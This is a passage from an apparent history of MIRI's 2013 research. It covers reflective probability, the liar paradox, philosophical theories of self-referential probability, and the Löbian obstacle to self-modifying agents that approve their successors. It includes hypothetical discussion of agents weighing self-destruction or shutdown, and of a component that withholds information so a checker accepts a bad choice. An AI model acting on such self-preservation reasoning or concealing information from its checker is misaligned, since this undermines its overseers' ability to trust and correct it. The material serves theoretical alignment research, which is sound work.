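Most of the discarded direction still follows from the principle. If P gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, endpoints included. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the principle would give probability 1 to the sentence stating this, leaving probability 0 for the original claim. Under the principle, P can assign probability 1 to the claim that a sentence's probability is within 0.00001 of 70 per cent, but in general it can't do the same for the claim that the probability is exactly 70 per cent.

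This small loss of precision is enough to disarm the liar. As before, P(G) < 1 leads to P(G) = 1, so P(G) = 1. Two things follow:

1. P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", because that sentence is equivalent to G.
2. For every rational ε > 0, P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − ε", because P(G) is in fact greater than 1 − ε.

These do not contradict each other, since each sentence of the second kind mentions one particular ε. But if the symbol P is read as the actual function, G is false, because its probability is exactly 1. P thus gives probability 1 to a false sentence, although the error is smaller than any fraction one could name.

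Liar sentences with a lower threshold are easier to picture. The philosopher Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, her doctoral thesis at Munich, adapts an example from Greaves. Alice's boss is so insecure that he will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and Alice cannot act. She will get the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. Let A be the sentence "Alice will be promoted", and let P give her degrees of belief:

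- If P(A) > 1/2, the principle gives probability 1 to "P(⌜A⌝) > 1/2". Then A has probability 0, which is a contradiction.
- If P(A) < 1/2, the principle gives probability 1 to "P(⌜A⌝) < 1/2". Then A has probability 1, which is also a contradiction.

So P(A) = 1/2. Since A is equivalent to "P(⌜A⌝) < 1/2", that sentence also has probability 1/2. Alice can be sure that her confidence in A is within any given margin of 1/2, but she must remain undecided about whether it is slightly below 1/2, because the paradox would return if she could settle that.

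Campbell-Moore also gives the opposite case, in which a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if you believe to at least degree 1/2 that you will. The same reasoning now excludes every degree of belief except 0, 1/2 and 1. Löb's theorem shows that the corresponding sentence about provability, Henkin's sentence, is provable, but the probabilistic principle does not settle the handstand case. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, which grew out of a workshop in Seattle, records an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to analyse these self-supporting sentences.

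### In what sense this defines truth

MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. It also claimed that the framework gave what seemed to be the first definition of truth "expressive enough for use in reflective reasoning". There is something to this. Let T consist of all the true sentences of arithmetic, a set that no algorithm can list but that the existence proof allows. P then assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By the reflection principle, it also assigns probability 1 to

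A ↔ P(⌜A⌝) > 1/2

for every arithmetical sentence A. This is the equivalence that Tarski required of a truth predicate, with "has probability above one half" in place of "is true".

Tarski's theorem still holds, because the equivalence fails for some sentences that contain the new symbol, including Alice's. If she is promoted, her sentence is true while its probability is below one half, and P gives that case probability 1/2. So the language has a predicate that works as truth for all of ordinary arithmetic but fails on certain sentences about P. This improves on a language in which the liar is undefined, because the sentences about P also have probabilities and one can reason about them. But it is less than "definition of truth" would normally mean, since a sentence such as G can have probability 1 and be false.

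### Why such a function exists

It remains to show that some coherent function satisfies the weakened principle. The proof treats this as an equation to be solved.

Let 𝒜 be the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to T. For P and Q in 𝒜, Q is *compatible* with P if Q assigns probability 1 to the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. A function satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it is compatible with itself.

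The idea behind such proofs is familiar in one dimension. A continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself must return its own input at some point, because its graph must meet the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, extends this to maps that send each point to a set of points. A version for infinite-dimensional spaces yields a P compatible with itself, provided four conditions hold.

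- **𝒜 is non-empty, convex and compact.** T is consistent and so has a model, and putting all the probability on a single model gives a member of 𝒜. An average of two coherent functions is coherent, which makes 𝒜 convex. Each function is a point in a space with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. Tychonoff's theorem shows that this space is compact, and 𝒜 is a closed part of it.
- **Every P in 𝒜 has a compatible Q.** Take a model of T, interpret the new symbol in it as the function P itself, and let Q put all its probability on that model. This works because T makes no claims about the new symbol.
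- **The functions compatible with P form a convex set.** If two functions assign probability 1 to a sentence, so does any average of them.
- **Compatibility survives limits.** Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ is compatible with Pₙ. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onwards. So each later Qₙ assigns probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, and Q does too.

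The last condition explains why the principle uses strict inequalities. If it used a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b instead, the numbers Pₙ(φ) could approach a from below without reaching it, and the argument about limits would fail. No other proof could fix this, because if P(G) = 1, the altered principle with a = b = 1 would also assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) = 1", which is the negation of G.

### What the theorem does not provide

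The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding one. There may be many, as the handstand example suggests, and the theorem doesn't single one out. A computer couldn't calculate any of them, even roughly. If T is PA, a program that approximated P could tell provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether their probability was near 1 or near 0. It would also have to return an answer for every other sentence, and logicians have long known that no program can do both. The result shows that a certain kind of self-knowledge is consistent, but not how to build a system that has it.

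The word "definability" in the paper's title can also mislead, because P is a new primitive symbol and the theorem does not provide a formula of the original language that defines the function. When T is all of true arithmetic, no such formula can exist, because it would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem shows is impossible.

A more serious limit for the institute's purposes is that P satisfies every instance of the principle but need not assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does. The liar sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", shows why. P already assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". Suppose it also assigned probability 1 to the sentence "for all φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then the sentence stating this has probability 1". It would then have to assign probability 1 to the claim that "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. If P also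 assigned probability 1 to the statement that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, it would have to assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) = 1", which is impossible because it already assigns probability 1 to the opposite.

If P assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, it therefore can't assign probability 1 to the reflection principle, even though mathematicians can prove from outside the system that both hold. This gap is awkward for an agent that has to justify relying on itself or on a copy of itself.

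P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n" for every positive whole number n that one can write down. It also assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", and any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. So, oddly, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that some n violates the first inequality, but probability 0 to each claim that a particular n does.

Such an n would have to be larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Logicians have known since the 1930s that arithmetic has *non-standard models*, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain extra numbers like this. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits the result to Benja Fallenstein, contains a proof that non-standard models are unavoidable in the new framework. If T extends PA, every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability zero to the theories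 in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and the symbol P stands for an actual function on sentences, so the random model in the earlier picture is never the intended one.

The proof relies on countable additivity, the usual rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive cases add up to the probability that one of them occurs. By this rule, if each claim "P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n" has probability 1, then the probability that they all hold together is also 1. The post also shows that if only finite additivity is required, a measure can assign probability 1 to the set of intended theories and still obey a version of the reflection principle. Using P therefore means accepting either non-standard numbers or a weaker notion of probability, and the liar sentence G has probability 1 in both cases.

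### Reception and revision

Gowers and the other mathematicians commented on the draft, and online readers also checked it closely. Several could not prove from the paper's original coherence rules that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p", and suggested adding a rule that equivalent sentences have equal probability. Another pointed out that the models of a language are too numerous to form a set, so "a probability measure over models" needs care. Using complete theories instead, as in the random construction above, solves this problem. These repairs concerned the exposition and did not threaten the main theorem.

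The researchers also hoped to apply this approach to set theory. Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, forced mathematicians to give up the rule that every property determines a set. If probabilities could resolve the liar paradox, they might also allow a version of that rule in which the probability that x belongs to the set equals the probability that x has the property. MIRI announced a second paper on set theory, though Yudkowsky warned at the time that this part might easily fail.

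The April 2013 workshop produced an improved reflection principle, one of the results whose write-up was long delayed. Christiano presented the work on 15 October in the Logic at Harvard series. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits him with the original idea and the later workshops with developing it. But in 2016 Campbell-Moore was still citing the paper as an unpublished manuscript. Logicians outside the institute therefore had mainly the November result to examine and build on.

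### Self-referential probability among logicians

Philosophers had also reached this problem, through their interest in rational belief and paradox. Hannes Leitgeb published a theory of self-referential probability in 2012, and Michael Caie discussed the subject in his 2011 thesis and a 2013 paper. Campbell-Moore, whose thesis Leitgeb supervised, remarks that Christiano and his co-authors came from computer science and thought such probabilities might matter for artificial intelligence.

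She also explains why one shouldn't simply ban the troublesome sentences. A hierarchy of languages, each able to discuss probabilities only in the languages below it, avoids self-reference. So does treating "the probability that" as an operator attached to sentences, like "not". But neither can easily express a general claim such as "Chris has some degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1". That claim requires a language that can quantify over sentences, and if the language also has enough arithmetic, the diagonal lemma brings back the liar paradox.

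Ordinary speech can produce the problem by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate who says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If he wins, he has unknowingly made a claim about his own claim.

Exact introspection is the principle that if P(φ) = x, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜φ⌝) = x". Because of the liar sentence, this principle conflicts with the ordinary laws of probability. Campbell-Moore describes the result of Christiano and his co-authors as an interesting proof that those laws are consistent with an approximate form of introspection, limited to open intervals. She prefers to keep introspection exact and restate it with a truth predicate, so that it concerns the truth of claims about probability. A consistent theory of truth then blocks the contradiction.

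The theory she uses for this adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of truth. She starts with sentences that do not mention truth or probability, uses them to settle others, and leaves undefined any that are never settled. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, an article that the thesis expands, some sentences therefore have only a range of probabilities, which for some may be everything from 0 to 1.

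Under this approach, even "the liar is true or it is not" no longer receives probability 1. It also brings back the undefined sentences that the 2013 draft was meant to avoid. But it can keep the ordinary numbers. Campbell-Moore's axioms include a rule for inferring "every number has property F" from the separate claims that 0 has it, 1 has it, and so on. Christiano's P violates this rule for G. Choosing between the approaches means giving up either definite probabilities for paradoxical sentences or both exact knowledge of one's own probabilities and the ordinary numbers.

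Leitgeb's approach keeps ordinary logic and ordinary probability in a different way, using Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth. One starts with any guess about which sentences are true, evaluates every sentence on that guess, and uses the results as the next guess. The truth values of ordinary sentences soon stop changing. The liar sentence switches between true and false at every step, so over a long run it is true half the time, and one can take that frequency as its probability.

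Leitgeb had described only the finite stages of this process and the first infinite one. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) extended the probabilities to sequences that continue beyond that stage. They also studied Probabilistic Convention T, the condition that the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. The finite case makes this plausible, because "φ is true" holds at one stage exactly if φ held at the stage before, and a shift of one stage does not affect the long-run frequency. The liar satisfies the condition because both probabilities are one half. However, Campbell-Moore concedes in her thesis that the method yields an endless series of interpretations, and that it is hard to say which is correct.

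Caie concluded, more radically, that self-reference may require a rational agent to violate the laws of probability. In Alice's case, the inaccuracy of a belief is the squared distance between its degree and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Alice may choose her degrees of belief, knowing that the choice affects her promotion. If she believes to degree 1/2 that she will be promoted, she will not be, and her error on that sentence is 1/4. She can then believe to degree 1 that she will not be promoted, with no error. Any other choice makes the total error larger. The coherent answer that Christiano's P gives, 1/2 for each sentence, has a total error of 1/2. Her most accurate beliefs therefore add up to 1.5 rather than 1.

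Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard also requires stranger things, including negative degrees of belief and different degrees of belief in equivalent sentences. She takes this as a reason to reject the standard. She thinks an agent should judge the accuracy of possible beliefs by its current beliefs, not by what would happen if it adopted them. A related argument is that incoherent beliefs expose an agent to sure losses from a bookmaker. She replies that in such cases the agent should not bet according to its degrees of belief.

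*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) examines which basic laws should govern a notion of probability that applies to sentences about itself. One obstacle is the Kaplan–Montague paradox, in which two attractive rules conflict. Factivity allows one to infer φ from P(φ) = 1, and Necessitation allows one to infer P(φ) = 1 once one has proved φ. Take a sentence K equivalent to "K does not have probability 1". If K had probability 1, then by Factivity K would hold, and so K would not have probability 1. Hence K does not have probability 1. This proves K, so Necessitation gives K probability 1, contradicting the previous step.

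Theories of truth differ in which of the two rules they give up. Christiano's function assigns probability 1 to everything that T proves, and also to G, which is false when read as a claim about that function. The November construction therefore gives up Factivity. This is tolerable in a theory of belief, since people are sometimes certain of false things, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim to have defined truth.

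## April 2013: agents that must trust their successors

The November construction describes a reasoner that has beliefs about its own beliefs but takes no actions. The trial was meant to study agents, and in April the institute returned to the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain the obstacle in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a paper of about 20,000 words released in June 2013 and updated in October.

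In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein traces the institute's research to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion". A machine as good as people at designing AI could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If the first machine has good goals, the outcome depends on whether those goals survive every later step. LessWrong describes an agent as *tiling* itself if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The paper is about what decision rule would lead an agent to approve successors that follow the same rule and have the same goals.

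### Why the agents act on proofs

The agents in the paper act only after proving a theorem about the consequences. Yudkowsky did not expect a real AI to work like this. He defended the choice in the post that released the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by pointing to how errors add up. Suppose each time a system rewrites itself, there is an independent one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic mistake. After a million rewrites the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, and after a billion it is practically certain. Testing a new version on sample problems can show that mistakes are rare, but that is not enough for a system that rewrites itself so many times.

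If a system's axioms are true, every theorem it proves is true, however many proofs it chains together. One can still doubt the axioms, but that doubt does not grow each time the system rewrites itself. Yudkowsky also expected the early rewrites to happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough to prove things about them.

Readers of the post suggested other ways to keep the total risk small. One observed that if the chances of failure at successive steps were 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, they would add up to less than 2 per cent. This is correct, but another reader asked why independent risks would shrink in this way. A more developed suggestion used probability theory. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the system, with 0 meaning a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose the system changes itself only in ways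 that do not lower the expected value of X. If X is now 0.99, its expected value at any later time is at least 0.99. Since X is never more than 1, the chance that it is still above 0 must also be at least 0.99, however many steps the system takes. A lasting guarantee can therefore come from probability as well as from logic. Another reader replied that this restates the goal without showing how to build a system that meets it. The proposer thought that even a restatement could help, because it suggests other designs, such as an agent that accepts a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later ones.

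Yudkowsky compared the paper's agents to a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Describing that machine is very far from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, but someone who cannot describe it even in principle is confused about chess and has no hope of building a player with limited resources. He admitted that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI. First-order logic, the formal logic that PA uses, is a poor way to represent most of the real world, and the paper uses it because logicians had already worked out how to reason about proofs in it. One of the main disputes of the following year was whether difficulties found in such a model matter in practice.

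### How the obstacle arises

Imagine a program that treats a patient and can choose from a cabinet of drugs. Its goal is to cure the patient. For each drug b, let Safe(b) be the sentence "giving b either cures the patient or changes nothing". The program has a theory T, such as PA with axioms describing the patient and the drugs, and it follows one rule:

**Do b only if T proves Safe(b).**

The paper's rule has the same form, with "the goal is achieved or nothing of importance happens" as the condition, and it always allows the agent to do nothing.

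Now give the program another possible action, s, which is to build a faster successor and let it treat the patient. The successor also uses T and follows the same rule. The rule applies to s as it does to any drug, so the program must prove Safe(s). It can get some of the way:

1. By reading the successor's code, it proves that the successor will give a drug b only if □Safe(b), that is, only if T proves Safe(b).
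2. It also proves that if the successor gives no drug, nothing changes.
3. What remains is to prove that if the successor does give a drug b, then Safe(b) holds. Given step 1, the natural way to do this is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every drug b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b).

So the program can finish the argument only if it can prove that every drug in the cabinet is safe. If one of them is poison, it cannot prove this unless T proves falsehoods. The successor would give the poison only if T proved the poison safe. Anyone who trusts T is confident that T won't prove this, but T cannot prove that it won't. If all the drugs are harmless, the program can approve the successor, but only because the successor's judgement no longer matters.

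The **Löbian obstacle** is that a program fails to approve a successor as careful as itself, because approval requires the reflection principle for the theory they share.

The program can avoid step 3 if the successor searches for proofs only up to some fixed length, because the program could then carry out the whole search itself and see which drug the successor would choose. But a program that can do this does not need a successor. The paper therefore requires agents to satisfy what it calls the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: an agent should not need to know exactly what its successor will do. In the formal model, an agent may prove statements about *all* the actions its successor takes, but may not rely on knowing a particular one in advance.

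The difficulty arises even if the program never builds a new machine. Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of the release post that the program's own future self is also an agent that will act on what T proves. If the program cannot prove that this future self will do no harm, it also has trouble justifying the decision to keep running. Another participant gave the example of an agent offered $10 to destroy itself. To refuse, the agent needs grounds for thinking that its later decisions will be worth more than $10, and it has none. On this view, the obstacle concerns planning in general, and self-modification is just the clearest case.

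### Weaker successors and other failed repairs

A stronger theory can prove that whatever a weaker one proves is true, so an agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". (For the argument above, φ may contain a variable that stands for any drug.) Let PA+2 be PA+1 plus every sentence of the form "if PA+1 proves φ, then φ", and so on. Suppose the first agent uses PA+3.

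| Agent | Theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | PA+3 | One that uses PA+2 |
| First generation | PA+2 | One that uses PA+1 |
| Second generation | PA+1 | One that uses PA |
| Third generation | PA | None with a theory on this list |

The founder's approval is justified. PA+3 proves that whatever PA+2 proves is true, so if the first-generation agent proves an action safe, then it is safe, and that includes the action of building the second generation. But after three generations the line stops. (PA can vouch for parts of itself that use only some of its axioms, but turning to those merely puts off the end.)

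Starting higher does not help much. An agent that uses PA+1000 gets only a thousand generations of successors. Combining PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on gives a single theory, PA+ω, which justifies trust in each of them. But an agent that uses PA+ω still has to give its successor a specific theory, perhaps PA+1,000,000, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered one. Logicians can extend the list far beyond PA+ω by numbering the theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

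The agents also get worse at mathematics with each generation, so a series of self-improvements would make them less capable. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones in reply. For each particular height, PA proves that the player always beats hydras of that height, but it does not prove the general statement that the player beats hydras of every height. PA+1 does prove it, because it can use the fact that all of PA's separate proofs exist and are correct. The third-generation agent in the table therefore can't prove something that its parent could.

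An early draft stated in a footnote that only a stronger theory can prove another theory consistent. A reader corrected this in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen had proved PA consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. This raised the hope that agents could alternate forever between two theories, A and B, that prove each other consistent, but two consistent theories cannot do this. Suppose that A proves B consistent and B proves A consistent. A can then prove that if A were inconsistent, B would prove it, because a proof of a contradiction in A can be checked by calculation. A can also prove that B would then be inconsistent, since B proves A consistent. Because A proves that B is consistent, it follows in A that A is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, A can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

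Another idea is to weaken the rule for acting. Since the program cannot get from □Safe(b) to Safe(b), perhaps it should accept either one, or a proof that there is a proof, and so on. One way to write this uses a condition OK(b) that refers to itself:

OK(b) ↔ Safe(b) or □OK(b).

The program would then do b whenever T proves OK(b), but the chain of proofs need not end in a real proof of safety. The definition makes □OK(b) → OK(b) provable for every b, so by Löb's theorem T proves OK(b) for every b, and the new rule allows every action, including the poison.

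The condition avoids that problem if it is written without self-reference, as "for some number k, there are k levels of proofs about proofs that end in Safe(b)". But the program then learns only that T proves that *some* k exists. To conclude that such a k actually exists, it would again have to assume that what T proves is true.

### The infinite waterfall

The paper contains two constructions that let agents keep approving successors indefinitely. The first, the infinite waterfall, uses an infinite series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., one for each generation. Each theory proves that the next can be trusted, so an agent with T₀ can approve a successor with T₁, which can approve one with T₂. No theory has to prove that it can itself be trusted, and all of them contain PA, so no agent's theory is ever weaker than PA.

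The simplest version fails. Suppose each Tₙ consists of PA and all the sentences "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". The theories then differ only in their subscripts, so adding 1 to every subscript in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. Let φ be 0 = 1. T₀ proves that if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, and that if T₁ proves φ, then φ. It therefore proves that if T₀ proves φ, then φ. By Löb's theorem, T₀ proves φ, so it is inconsistent.

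To stop this, the authors attach a condition to each step. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory and much stronger than PA. Now let Tₙ be PA together with all the sentences

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then ψ(n) is true for every n. For any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by decoding the number and checking that it isn't such a proof, so each theory can remove the condition and vouch for the next one. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for *every* n, because that would prove ZF consistent. The trick of adding 1 to every number no longer works, because it requires the condition to hold all along the series, and T₀ cannot prove that it does.

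The proof that T₀ is consistent uses the same gap. Take a theory PA*, somewhat stronger than PA, that can define truth for the language of PA and proves that PA's theorems are true. Suppose that T₀ proved something false. Then one of its axioms would have to be false, and it could only be one of the new ones. For a new axiom of T₀ to be false, ψ(0) must be true and T₁ must prove some false φ. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false, and so on. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

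This whole argument can be formalized in PA*, so PA* proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, PA* would prove that it is, and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves everything that PA* proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Therefore T₀ is consistent.

The construction shows that agents can approve successors indefinitely without dropping below a fixed level of mathematical strength, but the agents in it hold a strange belief. If ψ(n) held for every n, the trick of adding 1 would work again and T₀ would be inconsistent. This argument also works inside T₀, so T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means it proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, this is false, and T₀ can be true only of non-standard numbers like those in the November construction.

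Strictly speaking, the trust between generations is then also misplaced, because T₀ proves that everything T₁ proves is true, but T₁ also proves that ZF is inconsistent.

How much harm this does depends on the goal. A consistent theory that contains PA never wrongly proves a claim such as "this program will never give the poison". If the claim were false, the program would give the poison at some particular step, PA could verify this by calculation, and the theory would contradict itself. But a consistent theory can wrongly prove that something will eventually happen. An agent whose goal is to eventually cure the patient might plan to search for a contradiction in ZF and give the cure when it finds one. T₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the plan passes the test, even though the agent will never find a contradiction or give the cure.

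### Parametric polymorphism

The other construction came from Fallenstein, and it needs only one theory for all generations. Its language is that of PA with an extra symbol, κ, for a number about which the theory says very little. Call the theory Tκ. Besides the axioms of PA, it has for every sentence φ the axiom

**If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.**

For a sentence φ that doesn't mention κ, this says "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". So Tκ proves that its own proofs of such sentences are sound, on the condition that κ > 0. Löb's theorem does not turn this into a contradiction, because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0.

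A short induction on the value of κ, with all other symbols interpreted in the ordinary way, proves that Tκ is consistent. The new axioms all begin with "if κ > 0", so they are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is some number n, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms state that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ is replaced by (n + 1) − 1, which is n. This is what the previous step established, so the axioms are also true for n + 1 and, by induction, for every number.

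To see how agents use this, take a goal with a time limit. An agent performs an action b only if Tκ proves that after b no harm comes to the patient for κ steps. Suppose that it considers building a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and that the building takes one step. It can argue in Tκ:

- If κ = 0, there are no steps to check.
- If κ > 0, the building step itself does no harm. After that, the successor performs an action only if Tκ proves that no harm follows for κ steps. By the new axiom, no harm in fact follows for κ − 1 steps. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps.

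In both cases no harm follows for κ steps, as the rule requires. The agent therefore approves the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument, and so on indefinitely. Each generation loses one step by relying on the next generation's proof, but regains it because the successor starts one step later.

Human designers can draw a stronger conclusion. If Tκ proves that an action is harmless for κ steps, that theorem is true for every value of κ, so the action is harmless forever.

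The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. Tκ does not prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ were 0, the theorem they act on would guarantee nothing. They do the right thing for reasons that would hardly satisfy a cautious person in their position. It is also unclear what κ is supposed to mean to an agent that believes Tκ. In the paper's abstract, the authors say that their methods avoid the obstacle but concede that they only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

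Even so, polymorphism has clear advantages over the waterfall. All generations share one theory, and everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers whatever the value of κ, so the agents do not have to believe that set theory is inconsistent. Polymorphism does require a starting theory that is true of the ordinary numbers, and the waterfall's own theories cannot meet that requirement. Later in 2013, workshop participants found flaws in both constructions.

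Fallenstein's idea did not reach a formal audience until 2014, when Fallenstein and Nate Soares presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence. A reviewer whose remarks Open Philanthropy published said the idea had not appeared in peer-reviewed work and declined to count it as a contribution of a later paper. A reply points out that the idea had gone through peer review for the conference.

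### One rule for every action

MIRI credits the April workshop with improving Fallenstein's approach. Part of what needed improving was the way it treated self-modification. Fallenstein had first proposed the idea for a toy game in which the agent used one rule for ordinary actions and another for changing itself. Wei Dai's modification of that proposal had the same feature. With two rules, the Löbian obstacle is fairly easy to avoid:

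- An action on the outside world is acceptable if it leads to the goal.
- A change to the agent itself is acceptable if the changed agent will act only on proofs that its actions are acceptable by these same two rules.

The agent can change itself as long as the changed agent will have proofs that its actions are acceptable. It never has to infer that those actions really *are* acceptable. This resembles the self-referential condition OK(b), which allowed everything, but here outside actions still have to pass a test that mentions the goal.

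The paper rejects a separate rule for self-modification because an agent is part of the world it acts on. A new processor starts outside the agent and ends up inside, so it is unclear which rule should apply to plugging it in. A separate rule may also fail to restrain the agent, which could build a machine to make a forbidden change to it from outside. The paper calls the requirement of a single rule for all actions the *naturalistic principle*.

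In the comments on the release post, one of the researchers recalled being surprised and impressed when the polymorphism approach carried over to a system that respects this principle. The version with the medical program above is such a system, since it treats building a successor the same way as giving a drug.

The rule still has a weakness, because it never obliges an agent to act. A reader of the release post asked how the agents could decide whether to destroy themselves, given that the rule permits anything that leaves the world unchanged. The reply distinguished this from the older problem that an agent might be driven to shut down because it distrusts its future self. Polymorphism removes distrust of successors, but the rule still permits shutting down, and the paper's logical agents do not address that.

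### Agents with sensors

So far the parent has known everything relevant about the world. But a useful successor will learn things its parent did not know when building it. For example, the medical program might build a successor that has a thermometer and chooses a drug based on the reading.

One solution is for the parent to prove, for every possible state of the sensors, that the successor will act only if the theory, together with that reading, proves the action safe. This quickly becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no sensors have 1,048,576 possible states, and each additional sensor doubles the number.

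A person checking a program, by contrast, only needs to know that the thermometer is accurate and that the program reasons well from accurate readings. To let an agent reason this way, the authors needed to express that the successor's beliefs about the world, including future ones, are true. That requires a notion of truth, and by Tarski's theorem a language cannot define its own. They therefore used set theory, which can define truth within a particular mathematical structure, and added a set called "the territory" to represent the environment. The parent then proves that whenever the successor in the territory believes a sentence, that sentence is true in the territory. It follows, as a special case, that the successor believes the thermometer shows 39 degrees only if it does.

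This handles any number of sensors in one argument, but it brings back the ladder of theories. An agent that reasons this way uses ZF. Its builder has to believe that ZF describes some structure, because otherwise the agent's reasoning about the territory would be worthless, but ZF does not prove that about itself. So the builder needs ZF plus that assumption, the builder's builder needs a further assumption, and each generation is weaker than the one before. The authors expected that polymorphism would also work here, but they had not written out a proof. They also hoped for something simpler than using all of set theory to check a thermometer.

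### Expected utility

In most theories of rational choice, an agent should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The paper extends its agents in this direction, but its abstract describes the extension as "very crude".

Proof and probability respond differently to new information. If a set of axioms proves that a drug is safe, adding axioms never invalidates the proof. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. It allows one part of an agent to suggest proofs while a second part checks them. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, because the worst a bad suggester can do is fail to suggest a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing.

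Probabilities are not monotonic, meaning that new information can lower them as well as raise them. Suppose that an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and that a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The bet is worth $30, so the agent accepts it. If the agent learns that the coin has landed tails, the bet is worth only $10 and the agent should refuse it. A suggester that knows the coin landed tails can therefore get a bad bet accepted by withholding the result, since the checker will find no error in the calculation. Similarly, a parent that wants to approve a successor must show both that the successor calculates correctly and that it will not ignore important information.

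The authors avoid this by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. The parent can then trust the result again, because no relevant information is left to withhold. But this also removes most of the reason for using probabilities. The successor cannot even start with a probability for something it will observe later. If it had an axiom that the probability of rain is 0.7, then saw rain and added an axiom that the probability is 1, its theory would imply the contradiction 0.7 = 1. Ordinary probabilistic updating avoids this by replacing the old value with the new one, but axioms only accumulate. Nobody had yet described an agent that could use its probabilities to approve a successor, and the November paper did not do so either.

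Even with probabilities that behave well, the paper leaves open how an agent with limited computing power should use them. Such an agent cannot examine every possible action to choose the best. An obvious substitute is to accept any action whose expected value reaches a set level, but the paper gives an example of how weak this rule is. Suppose the level is 2 × 10¹⁵ units of value, and the agent has found an action that is certain to gain 10¹⁶. It may then choose a plan with a 30 per cent chance of taking that action, a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units. This absurd plan qualifies because its expected value is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵.

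The authors somewhat preferred a rule related to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, under which an agent keeps its current plan until it finds a better one. But the result depends on the order in which the agent finds the plans. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to save humanity from an asteroid, and its current plan is to do nothing. The first alternative it finds would save a thousand people and then shut the agent down. The agent adopts this plan because it is better than doing nothing, and so never looks for one that would save the rest.

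Yudkowsky considered these problems deeper than the Löbian obstacle. He said the long treatment of logic was partly meant to reveal them, because it is hard to state what goes wrong with probabilistic or limited agents without first having at least one exact example of an agent that approves its successors.

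## April and September 2013: cooperation by proof and problems in decision theory

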